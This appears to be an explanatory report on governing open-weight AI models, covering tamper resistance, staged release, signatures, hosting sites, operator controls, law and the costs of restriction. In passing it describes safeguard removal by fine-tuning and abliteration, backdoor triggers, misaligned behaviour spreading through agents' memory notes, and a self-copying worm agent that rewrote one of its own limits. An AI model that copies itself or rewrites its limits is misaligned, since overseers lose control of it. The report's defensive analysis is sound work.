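Tamper-resistant training doesn't work well yet. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, people can remove current protections within minutes, using a few dozen training examples. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods. Claims about newer methods are hard to compare because researchers have used different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) was designed to fix this and reports results for 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering.

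A developer could also confine a dangerous ability to one part of the network during training and leave that part out of the public version. Trusted users could still use the full model. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have shown this only on a small scale.

Since attackers can remove most safeguards, developers need to know what a model can do without them. OpenAI tested this before releasing gpt-oss, and the UK AI Security Institute considers filtering and audits with full access to the weights the two most important measures. Test results can lead a developer to withhold a dangerous model, though testing doesn't itself prevent spread. Testing matters more for larger models, because removing their safeguards tends to increase their dangerous abilities more.

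Most such tests measure how much a model helps with weapons or hacking. Developers could test for misaligned behaviour in the same way, by fine-tuning copies of a model on slightly flawed data, like the bad advice that caused emergent misalignment, and checking how the copies behave. This would reveal, before any derived models exist, some of the flaws they are likely to develop.

### Staged release and thresholds

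In a staged release, a developer gives a few people access first and widens it if nothing goes wrong. This gives testers time to find a flaw before others build thousands of derived models on the model or many systems come to share the flaw. OpenAI was similarly cautious in 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Mira Murati, who worked there at the time, later founded Thinking Machines. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) suggests that she may now take the same case-by-case approach, so her company's later models may not all be open.

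In its July 2026 account of the Inkling models, Thinking Machines lists several steps between a closed model and open weights. A developer can offer the model through a monitored API, let customers fine-tune it on the developer's servers, or give early access to vetted defenders. The company says it will choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step.

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026, and its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives 30 July as the release date of the smaller version. The company tested the models in 17 languages with text, images and audio, and fine-tuned them to find the worst they could do. It then decided that they would add little to the risk from existing open models. Four outside organisations tested Inkling for different problems, including help with weapons and harm to vulnerable users.

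Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) acknowledges that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests phrased indirectly or as role-play. The company advises operators to add a filter, such as Meta's Llama Guard, but anyone who wants harmful answers can leave it out.

Tse and colleagues give more explicit rules. They recommend stopping an open release at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because the developer can't rely on monitoring or blocked accounts afterwards. Developers should judge the model by what a well-resourced group could get out of it through fine-tuning, and consider how well society could withstand the resulting harm. The framework then sorts models into three zones:

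- **Green:** the developer can publish the weights, because the risk is acceptable even from copies without safeguards.
- **Yellow:** the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release.

The framework gives no formula for how much lower the threshold for open models should be, so two developers could reach different decisions about the same model. Tse and colleagues cite the staged release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as a good example. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through an API, and Z.AI published the weights last. The delay gave defenders a little time. But publishing the weights was as irreversible as any other open release, and the released version refused none of Irregular's simulated attacks. Nobody seems to have measured how much harm a staged release prevents.

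### Signatures and recorded parentage

After release, digital signatures can help people avoid copies of a model altered by someone other than the publisher. The publisher runs the model file through a calculation that produces a short code, then signs the code with a secret key. A user repeats the calculation on the downloaded file and checks the result against the signature. If anyone has changed even one parameter, the check fails.

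According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA's October 2026 guidance advises companies to verify where a model came from before testing how it behaves. A test might never include the trigger for a backdoor, whereas a signature check reveals any change to the file. If a model has no signature, companies should record its integrity as an unresolved risk. Signatures can't detect flaws already present when the publisher signed the file, so they offer no protection against accidental misalignment or a dishonest publisher.

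Makers of derived models could extend this protection by signing their own files and recording the code of the parent model. Users could then trace a model back to its original and check whether it descends from one with a known flaw. Without these records, researchers can sometimes infer a model's parent from its weights, or detect a hidden mark that the developer put in them. The UK AI Security Institute compares these methods to fingerprinting in criminal investigations. People can evade the methods with some effort, and the institute thinks the main obstacle is getting hosting sites to adopt them.

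### The powers of hosting sites

Hosting sites could require records of which models a new model was built from, check the identity of users who download dangerous models, scan files for malicious code, or remove a model. Some model files can run hidden programs when a user opens them, and scans may miss these. The security company F5 Labs, in research quoted by Help Net Security, warned against treating a site's scan as a guarantee.

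Removing a model slows its spread if the site acts quickly. For a model as popular as gpt-oss-120b, a month's delay would mean about 3 million more downloads. But people can keep and share copies they already have. For instance, a Hugging Face repository titled *Inkling* is presented as an independent mirror of that model and has no connection with Thinking Machines. The mirror is legal under Inkling's licence and would remain if the original were removed. A hosting site could look for such copies on its own servers, but not on private machines or other sites.

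Hosting sites could also warn people about flaws. A site that records which accounts download a model could notify them when its developer publishes a correction, which would help derived models get patched sooner. It could also put a warning on the page of every model recorded as derived from the flawed one. These page warnings would miss models whose parentage was not recorded correctly, and operators would still have to install the correction.

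### Incident reports and operators' controls

The developer of an open model depends on reports from operators to learn of misaligned behaviour after release, but operators may fear embarrassment or not know whom to tell. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers share warnings, monitor modified copies on public sites and learn from abuse of similar closed models. Even a few reports could reveal a pattern that no single operator would notice, such as the same odd note appearing in many agents' memory files. There is little evidence on how well reporting works for open models.

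Operators can act without waiting for a new version of the model. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend controls that companies can update quickly:

- filters on inputs and outputs
- limits on who can use the model and how often
- human oversight.

The guidance also advises companies to watch for new versions of a model, changes to the sites that distribute it and newly reported weaknesses. It covers risks such as hacking, data leaks, biased or harmful content and problems in how people interact with AI. None of its five broad risk categories is specifically about misaligned behaviour, though some of the 30 narrower types may cover it. The guidance is the first in a planned series, and later papers will deal with the systems around a model, where many controls on agents belong.

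Such controls are the main defence against spread through messages and memory, because the weights don't change when an agent reads a harmful note. Operators can restrict which agents may exchange messages, check notes before saving them and add a warning to each agent's prompt. They don't have to stop every contact. If each affected agent would otherwise pass the behaviour to $R_0$ others, operators need to cut effective contacts by more than

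$$1 - \frac{1}{R_0}$$

For an $R_0$ of 1.8, that is about 44%. Operators can hinder self-copying by blocking outgoing connections that an agent doesn't need and limiting its access to passwords and processors. These limits should be outside the agent's machine, because the Toronto worm rewrote one of the limits in its own code.

Operators can guard against correlated failure by keeping a backup that runs on a different model. They can limit the spread of hidden traits through training data by recording which model wrote each dataset and not using that dataset to train a model from the same base. Experiments support both measures, but most used test questions and small models.

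### How the law treats open weights

The EU AI Act partly exempts free and open-source general-purpose models. Their providers don't have to keep technical documentation for regulators or give it to companies that build on the model, but they must still respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. To qualify, a provider must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, so weights under a restrictive licence such as Llama's may not qualify.

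The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations falls into this category. Providers of these models have to evaluate them, carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks, even if the weights are open. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the Code acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release, so it emphasises safeguards before release and clear warnings to downstream users.

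The threshold leaves out many of the most-used models. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so a 10-billion-parameter model would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, far more than developers normally use. Models below that size accounted for about three-quarters of the downloads in the ATOM report. They are less dangerous individually, but they can still pass on flaws, and they run on the cheap machines that a self-copying agent could most easily find.

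People who modify a model can take on a provider's duties if they significantly change its abilities or risks. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Abliteration, which strips out a model's refusals, uses a tiny fraction of that, so by this measure someone who does it wouldn't become the model's provider. Tse and colleagues say in their November 2026 framework that it is still unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model and causes harm.

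Özcan and colleagues reviewed other countries' rules in July 2025 and found few specifically for open weights, with no enforceable framework for such models in the US and no specific one in the UK. That September, California passed SB 53, which required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with no exemption for open weights. China's 2023 rules on generative AI covered open and closed models but dealt mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. According to Tse and colleagues, a Chinese national standards committee has since issued non-binding guidance urging developers and open-source communities to agree on safety rules and prohibited uses.

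Licences are a weak substitute for regulation. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

### What restriction would cost

Restricting open weights would make it harder for outsiders to study the behaviour that the restrictions are meant to prevent. Researchers needed the weights to find the vectors involved in subliminal learning and to measure how much of a model's refusal mechanism survives fine-tuning. A developer could give selected researchers access instead, but the developer would then decide who could look for faults in its products. Tse and colleagues also point out that outsiders can use open weights to check a developer's claims.

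Users would also lose some control. A hospital might want to keep patients' records on its own computers, and speakers of a less common language might need to adapt a model that its developer has no commercial reason to improve for them. Companies would depend more on providers that can change prices or withdraw a service, and a defender's work could be blocked, as Hugging Face's was in July 2026. The financial cost is hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues cite a forecast that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run, but say little research covers open-weight AI specifically.

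Restricting releases would also achieve less if other developers kept publishing similar models. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. If a competitor released an equally capable model three months later, withholding the first would delay the risk by three months. The strongest open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3, was Chinese, so a US ban on publishing weights would not have prevented its release.

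A ban might move some users to models with weaker safeguards. In Thinking Machines' own tests, Inkling scored 78% for handling adversarial requests safely, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36%. But NVIDIA's open Nemotron 3 Ultra scored about the same as Inkling, so users would have had a comparable alternative.

A delay can still be worthwhile if defenders can use the extra time, as they can with software flaws. Longer delays would require the leading developers in several countries to agree on similar thresholds and keep to them when a competitor was about to release its own model.
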